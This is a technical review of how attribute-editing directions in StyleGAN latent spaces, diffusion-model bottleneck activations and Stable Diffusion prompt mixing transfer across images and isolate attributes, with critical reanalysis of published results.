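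The averaged (Fréchet) directions also scored higher than the local directions used to compute them. Choi and colleagues took 100 codes, generated 1,000 neighbours of each, and computed a separate DCI score for every neighbourhood. In StyleGAN2, the mean score was 0.740 for the Fréchet directions and 0.665 for Local Basis. The Fréchet directions also had the higher mean in the original StyleGAN (0.733 against 0.677) and in the StyleGAN2 variant (0.726 against 0.704).

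This is some evidence against the view that a direction fitted to one image must isolate attributes better there. It probably happens because singular vectors follow the amount of variation, and averaging over many faces removes the peculiarities of any one code. But the test uses wide neighbourhoods. It changes each of the 512 inputs by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical neighbour is about 11 units away in Z, half the length of a typical code. A smaller neighbourhood might favour Local Basis, and DCI doesn't involve editing images.

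### Straightening the space with a flow

Another response to a bent space is to straighten it. In *Semantic Unfolding of StyleGAN Latent Space*, Shukor, Yao and colleagues (2022) used a normalizing flow, a neural network that can run exactly in reverse, to map StyleGAN2's W+ to a new space of the same size, W*. Using labels for 40 attributes, they trained the flow to make each attribute separable by a flat boundary, widen the margin around that boundary, and preserve other attributes during an edit.

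If T is the flow and n is an attribute's direction in W*, the edited code is

$$w' = T^{-1}\big(T(w)+\alpha n\big)$$

The editor adds the same vector to every code in W*, so the direction is global in that space. Running the flow backwards turns this straight step into a curved path in W+ that depends on the starting face, so the direction there is local.

On photographs from CelebA-HQ, the average accuracy of a linear classifier rose from 0.834 in W+ to 0.916 in W*, and the accuracy for the hardest attribute rose from 0.635 to 0.796. DCI disentanglement rose from 0.67 to 0.73, and completeness from 0.53 to 0.58. Shukor and colleagues compared the edits only visually. In one example, adding lipstick in W+ turned a man's face into a woman's, while the same edit in W* better preserved his apparent gender.

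The accuracy gains are partly a result of training, because the flow was trained to let flat boundaries separate these same attributes. Shukor and colleagues describe separate training and validation codes for the final classifiers, but not for the flow itself. A flexible flow could also create a separation that was absent from StyleGAN2's own latent space. That wouldn't matter for photo editing, but it makes W* weaker evidence that the original model represents the attributes separately.

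In *Deep Curvilinear Editing*, Aoshima and Matsubara (2023) used attribute scores to compare three kinds of edit in StyleGAN2's W. One used straight global directions, WarpedGANSpace used directions that vary with position, and their own method used a flow. All three learned their directions without labels. Aoshima and Matsubara then looked for the direction that best matched each of six attributes: age, gender, race, bangs, and the head's up-down and left-right angles. They changed each target attribute by a fixed amount and measured the change in the other five, which gives 30 possible side effects.

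| Type of direction | Average side effect, relative to the target change | Severe side effects | Average identity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight and global | 61% | 4 of 30 | 24.9% |
| Varying with position | 60% | 6 of 30 | 24.5% |
| Flow-based | 51% | 1 of 30 | 16.1% |

A side effect is severe if it is at least 90% as large as the intended change. The averages here were calculated from the individual values in the paper. The identity averages printed in the paper are higher, apparently because the researchers divided the sum of six errors by five.

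Letting the direction vary with position barely improved isolation overall. It helped greatly with bangs but made the gender edit much worse. The flow did better on average, but its side effects were still half the size of the intended change.

Another drawback of directions that vary with position is that the result can depend on the order of edits. An age edit moves a face to a different place in W, where the gender direction may also differ. With WarpedGANSpace, reversing the order of these two edits changed the scores by 11.4% and 6.6%. With the flow, the differences were below 0.4%, because adding two fixed vectors gives the same total in either order. Aoshima and Matsubara note that their method assumes continuous change, so it does not suit attributes that are either present or absent, such as sunglasses.

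### Whether local directions give up transfer

A direction from Local Basis is specific to one image, so it does not meet the transfer criterion. The procedure works on any latent code and takes about 0.05 seconds, but it doesn't establish which directions correspond across images, so the third direction might change the smile in one image and the pose in another. In the published comparisons, researchers found the local direction for an attribute by picking the one most similar to a global GANSpace direction that someone had already named.

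This matching sometimes failed, and such failures can be mistaken for good isolation. In pictures from the Fréchet-mean paper, a Local Basis direction chosen to add clouds above churches left some skies without clouds, and one chosen to rotate cars had no visible effect.

Local directions lose transfer, and the evidence that they improve isolation is weak. Local Basis is supported by a few favourable example images, but its DCI score is lower than the Fréchet average's. WarpedGANSpace has nearly the same average side effect as straight directions. Local directions more reliably improve image quality on long steps. The flow-based methods lose less transfer because they learn one rule from many images and apply it to all of them.

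Work on eye images supports the same conclusion. *Gradient-Guided Exploration of Generative Model's Latent Space for Controlled Iris Image Augmentations* (2025) describes edits in StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2, that follow the gradient towards a target attribute. Edits in Z and W did not differ significantly in image quality or preservation of identity, though those in W reached the target faster. Following the gradient can evidently work even in a space poorly suited to global directions, so its success is little evidence of whether different images share a direction.

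In W itself, directions transfer to a limited extent. Tangent spaces at different points share some orientation, the strength of a direction's effect is fairly consistent, and averaged directions score higher than local ones on DCI even within wide neighbourhoods. The main limit seems to be how far one can move before the image deteriorates. *PolyGandr* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, still criticises straight-line edits because they may cross sparsely populated regions and lose their meaning elsewhere.

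None of these experiments applied one direction at one fixed strength to held-out faces and reported how much the target change varied. FID can't replace that test, because a set of faces can be realistic even if the edit left many of them unchanged. The Fréchet directions would be good candidates for the test, since they are already built by averaging over 1,000 codes.

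## Directions in the bottleneck activations of diffusion models

StyleGAN computes its code w once per image, so an editor can add a direction to it. A diffusion model runs the same denoising network dozens of times per image, and each run produces new activations. The activations at the network's narrowest point, the bottleneck, are one candidate for an equivalent of W.

### The bottleneck and h-space

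The first half of a U-Net, the encoder, turns the noisy image into smaller and smaller grids of numbers with more and more channels. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grids again and outputs an estimate of the noise. The bottleneck lies between the two. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) studied a model from Google that generates faces. Its input is a 256 × 256-pixel colour image, or 196,608 numbers, and its bottleneck has 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers. Skip connections carry intermediate results from the encoder directly to the decoder, so some information never reaches the bottleneck.

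Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed the bottleneck activations as a latent space for editing and named it h-space. A point in h-space consists of the activations $h_T,\dots,h_1$ from all the denoising steps. For the face model, that comes to 1.6 million numbers in a run of 50 steps. An edit adds an offset at each step:

$$h_t^{edit}=h_t+\gamma v_t$$

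Here $v_t$ is the part of the direction that belongs to step t, and γ is the edit strength. The model needs no retraining. Because the network computes $h_t$ from the current noisy image, an offset at an early step also changes the activations at every later step.

The offset works by changing the network's noise estimate ε, which the sampler uses twice. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, each step computes

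$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon,\qquad P_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

$P_t$ is the current estimate of the finished picture, and the other term puts back some of the noise. The number $\alpha_t$ rises from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean picture. Suppose an offset changes ε by δ at a step where α rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The first term then changes by −0.77δ and the second by +0.63δ, so the changes mostly cancel, leaving −0.14δ.

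Kwon, Jeong and Uh avoid the cancellation with a sampler called Asyrp, which applies the offset only when it computes $P_t$. In this example, Asyrp makes the edit more than five times as strong. Haas and colleagues found that applying the offset to both terms and adjusting the strength gave very similar edits, with one pass through the network per step instead of two.

### The claims of transfer and additivity

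Kwon, Jeong and Uh used the directional CLIP loss to train a small network that turns the current activations into an offset for an edit described in text. Although this network could produce a different offset for every image, they reported that h-space is homogeneous, meaning that the same offset has the same effect on different images. They also reported that it is linear, so scaling an offset scales the change in the picture, and adding the offsets for two attributes changes both. They applied the method to three versions of the denoising network and to models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits.

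All of these properties would follow if each attribute score were a linear function of the activations, as Shen and colleagues assumed for PGGAN's codes. But side effects would then add up too. If a smile direction and an age direction each make a face more masculine, applying both would make it more masculine than either does alone, which is consistent with additivity. Homogeneity is the same as the transfer criterion, but neither homogeneity nor additivity is evidence of isolation.

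### Principal components and random directions

Haas and colleagues looked for directions without CLIP or labels. They generated many faces, saved the bottleneck activations, and ran principal component analysis (PCA) separately at each denoising step. Each editing direction combines the components with the same rank from every step. PCA doesn't guarantee that the third component at one step represents the same attribute as the third at the next, and the sign of each component is arbitrary. In the published pictures, several components still have clear effects, including changes in pose, gender, age and smile.

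A control experiment compared the two leading components with random directions of the same length. The components changed pose and gender, while the random directions barely altered the picture, and larger random steps soon degraded it. The activations contain 32,768 numbers, so a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular attribute direction, with a typical cosine of about 0.006, and is unlikely to produce a change such as a smile. The comparison shows that recognisable changes lie along a few special directions. It does not show that each component changes only one attribute, because a component that changed gender and age together would also have had a clearer effect than the random directions.

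In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) got worse results from PCA. Their components changed expression, head rotation and age, but with severe distortion or entanglement. This might be because they used a different face model and summed each bottleneck channel over all positions in the grid, which discards information about where a feature appears. Both teams judged their components from example pictures, so the evidence that PCA isolates attributes in h-space is weak.

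### Directions found on one face and used on others

Most of the components that Haas and colleagues found change the whole face. The smile was the only one they saw confined to a single region. To find more local changes, such as closing the eyes, they computed the directions in which a small change to one image's bottleneck activations most changes the network's output. These directions are singular vectors of a Jacobian, as in Local Basis. The full Jacobian would have 6.4 billion entries for this model, so they used an iterative calculation that finds the leading vectors without storing it. If a user marks a region of the image, the calculation finds the directions that change that region most.

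The resulting edits open or close the eyes, raise the eyebrows and move the mouth. The researchers calculate each direction from the activations at one step of one image, but apply it at every step. Directions found on one face produced similar changes in several others when applied at the same strength.

This is a better test of transfer than the StyleGAN2 experiments with Local Basis, because it applies one face's vector to another face at a fixed strength. But the evidence is again a selection of pictures. Nobody measured how far each face's eyes opened, so it is unknown how much the effect varies between faces.

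### Labelled directions and the effect of projection

To find directions for named attributes, Haas and colleagues scored generated faces with a classifier for the 40 CelebA attributes and a separate network for head pose. For each attribute, they subtracted the average bottleneck activations of the lowest-scoring faces from those of the highest-scoring ones. In their pictures, a smile direction became stable after a few labelled examples. The same subtraction on the starting noise took more than 200 examples to produce a similar result.

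The labelled faces can also be real photographs. Haas and colleagues used photographs of 100 people with neutral and intense expressions, ran the denoising process backwards to recover their bottleneck activations, and computed directions for expressions such as happiness and surprise. Applying these directions changed the expressions of generated faces. They also edited expression, pose, age and eyeglasses one after another on two faces, and each change remained visible as they added the next.

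Directions computed this way were entangled, so the researchers corrected them by projection, which subtracts the parts that point along other attributes' directions. They tested the correction by editing 100 random faces, repeating the experiment ten times, and scoring the results with CLIP. To score glasses, for example, they used CLIP to compare each picture with the phrases "A person wearing glasses" and "A person". The table gives the average change in each score before and after projection. Bold marks the attribute the edit was meant to change.

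| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | **0.26 → 0.24** | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | **0.32 → 0.38** | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | **0.74 → 0.59** | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | **0.66 → 0.39** | 0.09 → 0.07 |
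| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | **0.41 → 0.44** |

Before projection, the smile, glasses and hat edits each changed some other attribute more than the one they targeted. The glasses edit, for example, changed the age score by 0.68 and the glasses score by 0.32. After projection, every edit changed its target attribute most. Averaged over the table, side effects fell from 75% of the intended change to 28%.

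This is a large improvement, but some of it comes from weaker edits. For example, the intended change in gender fell from 0.66 to 0.39. As a share of the intended change, the gender edit's average side effect still fell from 51% to 23%.

Two of the remaining side effects are hard to reconcile with the idea that perpendicular directions have separate effects. After the researchers removed the glasses direction from the age direction, the age edit still changed the glasses score by 0.38, almost as much as before. The glasses edit changed the hat score by 0.36, up from 0.14 and nearly equal to its effect on glasses. As with StyleGAN's age direction in W, the direction that changes the picture most may differ from the one that separates the labelled groups.

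CLIP's scoring may also explain part of the pattern. The change in gender is exactly 0.66 for four of the five original edits, including the one for hats, which suggests that the score had reached its limit. For example, if CLIP classified about a third of the unedited faces as men, any edit that turned every face into a man's would change the score by about 0.66. The four edits could then differ in how strongly they affect gender without the table showing it.

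All of these results come from models of faces, which appear at a similar size and position in the training photographs. Haas and colleagues repeated the unsupervised searches on models of churches and bedrooms, and found directions that changed the pictures but were harder to interpret than those for faces. A plausible explanation is that a single offset is less likely to have the same effect on every picture when the layout varies. In a face model, a given place in the 8 × 8 grid usually corresponds to the same feature, such as an eye, but no place corresponds to the window in every bedroom. The experiments don't test this explanation.

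### One direction for every image and every step

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find directions without labels. The network takes an image's activations, the index of a candidate direction and a random strength, and computes an offset. A second network takes the images before and after the edit and predicts which direction and strength produced the change. Training both together favors directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

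A third network, a discriminator, penalises edits that make the picture unrealistic. In one experiment without it, the method turned all the handwritten digits into the same meaningless pattern. A direction that does this has the same effect on every image, so it would score perfectly on a test of transfer that did not measure picture quality.

Because the offsets depend on the image, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a fixed offset could replace them. They averaged the offsets for 20 random images to get one direction per denoising step, then averaged those directions over the steps to get a single vector to add at every step. Using a model trained on CelebA-HQ, they applied the individual offsets, the 20-image average and the single vector to real photographs from FFHQ. All three had almost the same effect.

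The result supports two of the 2022 claims, transfer between images and consistency across steps, using photographs from a different collection than the training data. However, Zhang and colleagues show it for only two edits. They searched for more directions than they expected to be separable, and many of those they found were entangled. For example, one direction for digits changed both thickness and width. They show examples only of directions they considered approximately disentangled, so the two successful edits may not be typical.

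Human ratings give a better idea of the whole set. Sixteen people with a background in computer vision looked at eight examples of each direction. They rated a direction 1 if every example changed smoothly, all eight changed consistently, and the change was easy to interpret, and 0 otherwise. The average rating for the 256 candidate directions in the face model was 0.28, yet the prediction network identified the direction 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. For the simpler digits model, with 32 candidates, the average rating was 0.52 and the network's accuracy was 77%.

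Most of the face directions therefore had effects that a network could distinguish but people found inconsistent, abrupt or hard to interpret. The raters gave a single score covering all three requirements, so the low average does not show how many directions failed to transfer and how many mixed several attributes.

### Shared directions in a curved space

The noisy image $x_t$ could also be edited, but its geometry makes this difficult. For the 256 × 256 face models, the starting noise is a vector of 196,608 random numbers, and its length is almost always within a few units of 443. The midpoint between two random starting noises has a length of only about 314, which the sampler would almost never draw. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore describes the noise as lying on the shell of a sphere. Its pictures show that even a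 path along the shell passes through entangled regions.

Park and colleagues measured the bending with 50 pairs of images. They divided the path between each pair into 30 segments and added up the geodesic distances between the tangent spaces at successive points, using the bottleneck activations to measure how the image changes. The total averaged 10.29 for a straight path, 7.69 for a path along the sphere, and 5.98 for a path that followed the local directions step by step. The local directions therefore change much more than necessary along a straight line through the noisy images.

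Park and colleagues found that different images have similar leading directions in h-space, the space of bottleneck activations. They computed each image's directions from the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image to the bottleneck. Across 100 images at the first denoising step, the leading directions of different images matched each other much better than random directions did. Park and colleagues then averaged the closest matches to make global directions. In their examples, one global direction rotated different faces, and others changed age or, for dogs, the amount of fur.

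The shared directions are compatible with the curved space because the method averages directions in h-space, where they stay nearly the same from face to face. To edit a new face, the method uses that face's Jacobian to convert the shared direction into a change to its noisy image. This change can differ between faces.

The shared directions are easiest to find at the start of generation. At the first step, about 25 directions accounted for most of the response in the bottleneck, but late steps required around 100, and no small group dominated. Edits at the first step changed hair colour and length, while edits halfway through changed make-up, wrinkles and facial expression. A direction may therefore be consistent across steps for some attributes but not for others.

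Park and colleagues also report failures of isolation. Their direction for long hair turned a man into a woman, which they attribute to the lack of long-haired men in the training photographs. Karras and colleagues had used the same gap in the data to explain entanglement in a GAN's input space, and such entanglement also occurs in a diffusion model's bottleneck.

### Whether the bottleneck determines the image

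Haas and colleagues generated two faces and swapped their bottleneck activations at every step, leaving the starting noise and all later noise unchanged. Gender and other broad features of the face moved with the activations, but the background stayed. They concluded that h-space is not a complete latent representation. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, used the same property to insert the content of one image into another by combining their bottleneck features. This incompleteness can also help with face editing, because a direction with little control over the background is less likely to change it by accident.

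In a similar experiment, Schaerf (*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, 2025) generated two images in parallel and inserted one layer's activations from the second into the first at every denoising step. She repeated this for each layer in several text-to-image models. Some layers mainly controlled the composition, others the content, and others the colours and surface details, but no single layer determined the whole image.

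The important layers were also late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, but in the bottleneck and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the decoder in Kandinsky. Schaerf found similarly specialised layers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which use transformers instead of a U-Net. She contrasts these models with GANs, where one compact code determines nearly everything in the picture. In her view, diffusion models no longer fit the usual idea of a latent space as a single map on which nearby points give similar images.

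Her earlier essay, *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024), was more favourable to h-space. She accepted the evidence that h-space is a semantic space that can be disentangled, but pointed out that each denoising step has a separate latent space. She also cited work on colour in which StyleGAN's latent space arranged colours similarly to human perception, while diffusion models' latent spaces did not.

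Reading activations directly, instead of editing them, raises a different problem. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) used the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to study the model's associations, such as whether "a doctor" is closer to "a male doctor" or "a female doctor". They describe the activations from ordinary generation as noisy, entangled and highly dependent on the denoising step, although directions trained for a particular edit can stay consistent across steps. They therefore added a component that predicts the finished image in one step, and recorded the bottleneck activations from that prediction.

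With this change, the measurements became fairly stable. Chef, construction worker and police officer were closer to their male versions. Replacing "male" and "female" with "man" and "woman" in the gendered prompts gave results that correlated at 0.92 with the originals. Zeng and colleagues also averaged the vectors for concepts such as curly hair and added them to new generations, and the resulting images showed the attribute in the examples they give.

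The difference between two average activations can give a usable smile direction even if any single image's activations are too noisy to give one. If each image's activations vary randomly around a common value, averaging 100 images reduces the random part to a tenth of its size. Averaging does not remove consistent side effects, however, such as the change in age from Haas and colleagues' original glasses direction.

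Schaerf's finding is also compatible with the successful edits, because controlling one attribute requires much less than determining the whole image. The image can be written as g(h, r), where h is the bottleneck activations and r is everything that reaches the decoder by another route. Swapping h leaves the old background in place, which shows that r matters. A smile direction can still transfer if moving h along it has about the same effect for different values of r. The layer-swapping experiments replace all of a layer's activations at once, so they don't test this condition.

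The two sides disagree on how far the results for h-space extend to other models. The best evidence for transferable directions comes from models trained on one kind of picture, mainly aligned faces. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 determines most of the content late in the encoder, that information can reach the decoder through skip connections, and an offset in the bottleneck may have less control over it. Park and colleagues' experiments with Stable Diffusion give this concern some support. They found fewer usable directions than in the face model, and a few produced abrupt changes. One direction zoomed out from several different pictures, but these all came from the same prompt, and each new prompt needed its own set of global directions.

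## Prompt mixing in Stable Diffusion

Wu and colleagues changed the prompt partway through denoising instead of editing activations. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, without retraining it, and concluded that the model meets both criteria.

### Switching the prompt after the first steps

Both pictures in a comparison start from the same noise $X_T$, so any difference between them comes from the text. With "a photo of person", the model generates someone with a neutral expression. When Wu and colleagues replaced this with "a photo of person with smile" at every step, the picture showed a smile on a different person. When they made the replacement only in the later steps, the original person smiled. If $c^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the neutral prompt and $c^{(1)}$ the embedding of the prompt with the smile, the successful version is

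$$c_t=c^{(0)}\ \text{ for } t>t',\qquad c_t=c^{(1)}\ \text{ for } t\le t'$$

Here t counts down from T to 0, and t′ is 0.7T. In a run of 50 steps, the neutral prompt guides the first 15 and the smile prompt guides the other 35. The switch is late only compared with full replacement, which uses the smile prompt from the first step.

The best switching point depends on the attribute. Switching at 0.8T gave a church red brick walls or a sunset without changing its structure, but did not work for two other attributes in the same test. A Renaissance style needed a switch at 0.9T, after only five neutral steps. Switching earlier strengthens the edit but risks changing more of the original picture, so a user has to search for a good value each time. *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism* (2024), which switches a sensitive attribute partway through to make generated images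 fairer, also searches for the switching point.

### Why the early steps fix the person

Several experiments show that diffusion models determine the broad features of an image first. *Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) changed one word of a prompt such as "Two balls on the street" during part of the run. The first interval controlled the layout, the second the shapes of the objects, and the last their texture. In *AID* (2024), five steps of a 25-step run under the prompt "dog" were enough to fix the content as a dog, and switching to "car" then had very little influence. A switch at the same relative point did turn a church to brick, which doesn't require a change of shape.

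A simplified calculation shows how the same switch can change a smile and spare the person. Suppose that a feature of the clean picture has two possible values, +d and −d, where d is larger if the feature affects more of the picture. The noisy picture contains $x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$, where α again rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. If the run so far has been heading towards +d, a typical x favours +d over −d by log-odds of

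$$\frac{2d^2\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A prompt can also favour one value, and by Bayes' rule its log-odds add to those from the noisy picture. In this example, the new prompt favours −d by log-odds of 3, or about 20 to 1. The table gives the evidence in the noisy picture that the prompt would have to outweigh.

| Feature | α = 0.1 (early) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 (late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, d = 3 | 2.0 | 18 | 72 |
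| Smile, d = 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

Early in the run, the prompt's value of 3 outweighs both kinds of evidence, so a new prompt can change both the person and the expression. At α = 0.5 it can change only the smile, and at α = 0.8 it can change neither. The values of d are invented, but the calculation also suggests why the best switching point varies. Red brick covers a whole building, so the wall material becomes fixed in the noisy picture earlier than a small detail would.

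*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proves a more general version for data made up of distinct groups. It shows that a generated sample's group is determined within a limited time interval, and bounds that interval using the separation between the groups and the spread within them. *Blink of an eye* (2025) looks for a simpler theory that also covers language models.

A prompt about a smile probably favours another person because training photographs captioned with a smile also differ in their people, poses and framing. *ConceptWeaver* (2026), a study of a related family of generators, describes prompt conditioning as coupling all the concepts in a prompt into one entangled signal. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) gives an example in which the model was prompted with "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday" and generated a night sky and a moon in its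 first steps. When the run began with "dog" and "bird" in place of "wolf" and "bat" and switched to the original prompt later, the picture showed both animals at midday. Switching prompts late can therefore avoid the effect of an entanglement without removing it from the model.

*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) concludes that the prompt has most of its effect in the early steps, and that the model can then fill in the details without it. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, because they come partly from switching the text off after the early steps. A model that can finish a neutral face without the prompt may still respond to a new prompt for a smile.

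The other is a study of Stable Diffusion 1.4's internal activations, *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025). Its interventions could change an image's style in the middle stage but not in the early stage, and at the end they made only minor changes to texture. A Renaissance prompt introduced at 0.9T stays in place through the middle steps, so it may have its main effect there. A successful switch shows that the prompt was introduced early enough, but not which of the remaining steps produced the edit.

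### Optimising fifty mixing weights

Instead of choosing one switching point, Wu and colleagues mix the two embeddings at every step:

$$c_t=\lambda_t c^{(1)}+(1-\lambda_t)c^{(0)}=c^{(0)}+\lambda_t\left(c^{(1)}-c^{(0)}\right)$$

A run of 50 steps has 50 weights, $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_{50}$. A hard switch is the special case where every weight is either 0 or 1. The second form of the equation resembles a GAN edit, with the difference between two prompts as the direction and $\lambda_t$ as an edit strength that can change at each step.

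The method generates a neutral image $X_0^{(0)}$ and a mixed image $X_0^{(\lambda)}$ from the same noise, then adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{clip}\left(X_0^{(0)},X_0^{(\lambda)},c^{(0)},c^{(1)}\right)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{perc}\left(X_0^{(0)},X_0^{(\lambda)}\right)$$

The first term is the directional CLIP loss, which rewards the requested change, and the second is the perceptual loss, which penalises any change. Wu and colleagues set β, the weight on the perceptual loss, to 0.05 for people and 0.03 for scenes, because accidental changes are less acceptable in a face.

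Wu and colleagues also started the optimisation from a late switch. For people, the initial weights were 0 for the first fifth of the run and 1 afterwards. For scenes, they were 0 for the first tenth and then 1.2, which is 20% beyond the embedding of the styled prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore found the neutral-first schedule by hand, and the optimiser only had to refine it.

Editing a real photograph takes an extra stage, because nobody knows which noise would produce it. Wu and colleagues run the denoising equation in reverse under the neutral prompt, which gives a series of noisier versions $\hat X_1,\dots,\hat X_T$. This reversal is only approximate, so they record the error at each step,

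$$E_t=\hat X_{t-1}-a_t\hat X_t-b_t\,\epsilon(\hat X_t,t,c^{(0)})$$

and add $E_t$ back when they run the model forwards. Under the neutral prompt, the other terms cancel and each step lands exactly on $\hat X_{t-1}$, so the run ends at the original photograph. During an edit, the prompt mixture changes but the corrections stay the same.

### Which attributes can change alone

Wu and colleagues took a list of objects and attributes from earlier work on disentanglement, generated five neutral images for each object, and optimised the weights on those images. They judged the results by eye.

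| Subject | Separated successfully | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Children's drawing, cyberpunk and anime styles; wooden and red brick buildings; sunset, night and snow; cherry blossom, rainbow, foothills | Cake toppings; removing people from a street |
| People | Renaissance, Egyptian mural, sketch and Pixar styles; young, tanned, male; smiling, crying, angry | Hats, hair colours, earrings |

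The method can change styles and materials across the whole picture and make some local changes, including to facial expressions. It fails mostly on small objects. For example, adding a topping to a cake also changed the cake's style, and adding an accessory changed the person wearing it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model has weaker control over fine details.

Size can't be the whole explanation, since a smile also occupies a small part of a portrait. The mixing weights act on the entire embedding and cannot confine an edit to one region. If the prompt for a hat also makes another kind of person more likely, the weights can only delay or weaken both effects together. An InterFaceGAN user can subtract the gender direction from the age direction, but the 50 mixing weights offer no similar way to separate the hat from its wearer. This explanation fits the table, although Wu and colleagues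 did not test it.

They compared their method with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes a diffusion model separately for every edit, on real photographs. They applied four edits to 20 faces from CelebA (tanned, male, sketch and Pixar) and four to 20 photographs of churches (golden, wooden, snowy and red brick). Eleven workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw both results in random order. The workers chose which result better showed the attribute while looking natural, which better preserved the rest of the original, and which was better overall.

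The raters favoured prompt mixing for six of the eight edits, in almost all of the three respects, and DiffusionCLIP for the other two, sketch and Pixar. DiffusionCLIP often changed too much. For instance, when it made a church golden, it also turned the sky and the ground gold.

Asking raters separately about the attribute and the rest of the picture tests isolation better than a single vote would. But all eight edits are global, the kind the method handles best, and the raters saw no smiles, hats or earrings. The result also shows only which method did better, and a rival that turns the sky gold is easy to beat at preserving the rest of the picture.

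The corrections $E_t$ also complicate the comparison, because they come from the source photograph and push every edited run towards it. Some of the preservation the raters saw may therefore be due to the inversion procedure rather than to Stable Diffusion separating attributes. The generated images don't have this problem, but the only evidence of isolation for them is a set of pictures that nobody rated or scored for side effects with attribute classifiers.

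### What transfers to a new image

To test transfer, Wu and colleagues applied the learned weights, unchanged, to new images of the same kind of object with the same target attribute. The weights for a castle in the style of a children's drawing worked on another castle, and the weights for a smile worked on another person. The paper shows these results in pictures and gives no success rate. It includes no examples of applying weights learned on one kind of object to another kind.

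The edit preserved an unseen person's identity, including details such as a badge or a beard, better after training on five images than after training on one. A schedule fitted to one image can therefore produce the attribute in a new image but lose part of that image.

Wu and colleagues also trained the weights separately on three images and compared the resulting lists. The cosine similarities for the three pairs were 0.88, 0.92 and 0.94 for smile, but 0.63, 0.70 and 0.79 for tanned. The researchers describe these similarities as high and take them as evidence of robustness.

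These cosine similarities are less impressive than they look, because even two lists of 50 independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, since all the entries are positive. The values for tanned are close to that or below it, even though optimisation for people started from a common schedule. For hard switches, the cosine similarity between a switch at 0.8T and a later one at $t'$ is $\sqrt{t'/0.8T}$. The smile values therefore match the similarity between a switch at 0.8T and one at about 0.62T to 0.71T, and the lowest value for tanned matches that between switches at 0.8T and 0.32T. Cosine similarity also ignores overall strength, so a list and its double have a similarity of 1.

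Yet according to the paper, weights trained on different images gave similar results on the same unseen image. If that is true of "tanned" as well as "smile", quite different schedules can produce much the same edit. That would be useful to users, but it would weaken the idea that the weights represent the attribute.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 represents a prompt with 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, and all the information about smiling is in $c^{(1)}$. The 50 weights only specify when to apply that prompt and how strongly. If an editor kept the smile weights but replaced the two prompts with "a castle" and "a castle, covered by snow", the edit would be a request for snow. With a StyleGAN smile direction, by contrast, the vector reused across faces encodes the smile itself.

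These experiments transfer a learned schedule for mixing prompts from one image to another. Smiling appears in the new image because the model follows prompts, as it was trained to do for any face. The experiments add that a schedule that kept the first person otherwise unchanged did the same for another person, which is evidence about whether isolation carries over to new images. This result meets the transfer criterion as Wu and colleagues worded it, because the learned parameters work on other images. It is much weaker evidence that the model represents smiling in one reusable form.

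Two controls would show how much the learned weights contribute. The first applies the untrained starting schedule to the same unseen images, and the second uses the weights learned for "smile" with the prompt for "tanned". If these edits were as good as the original ones, the weights would contain little that is specific to an image or an attribute. Wu and colleagues report neither control. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026), which switches between two modes of an image editor during denoising, has controls of this general kind. It varies the text, the source image and the timing separately, so that a gain can be traced to one of them.

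### Later tests of the switching point

In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measure late switching on five newer models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. They start with a neutral prompt, switch to one containing the concept at a chosen step, and use a vision-language model to check whether the finished picture shows it. Repeating this with 100 random seeds gives the concept insertion success, the share of pictures where the concept appears. They first discard seeds that produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The study covers about 800 combinations of a concept and a context.

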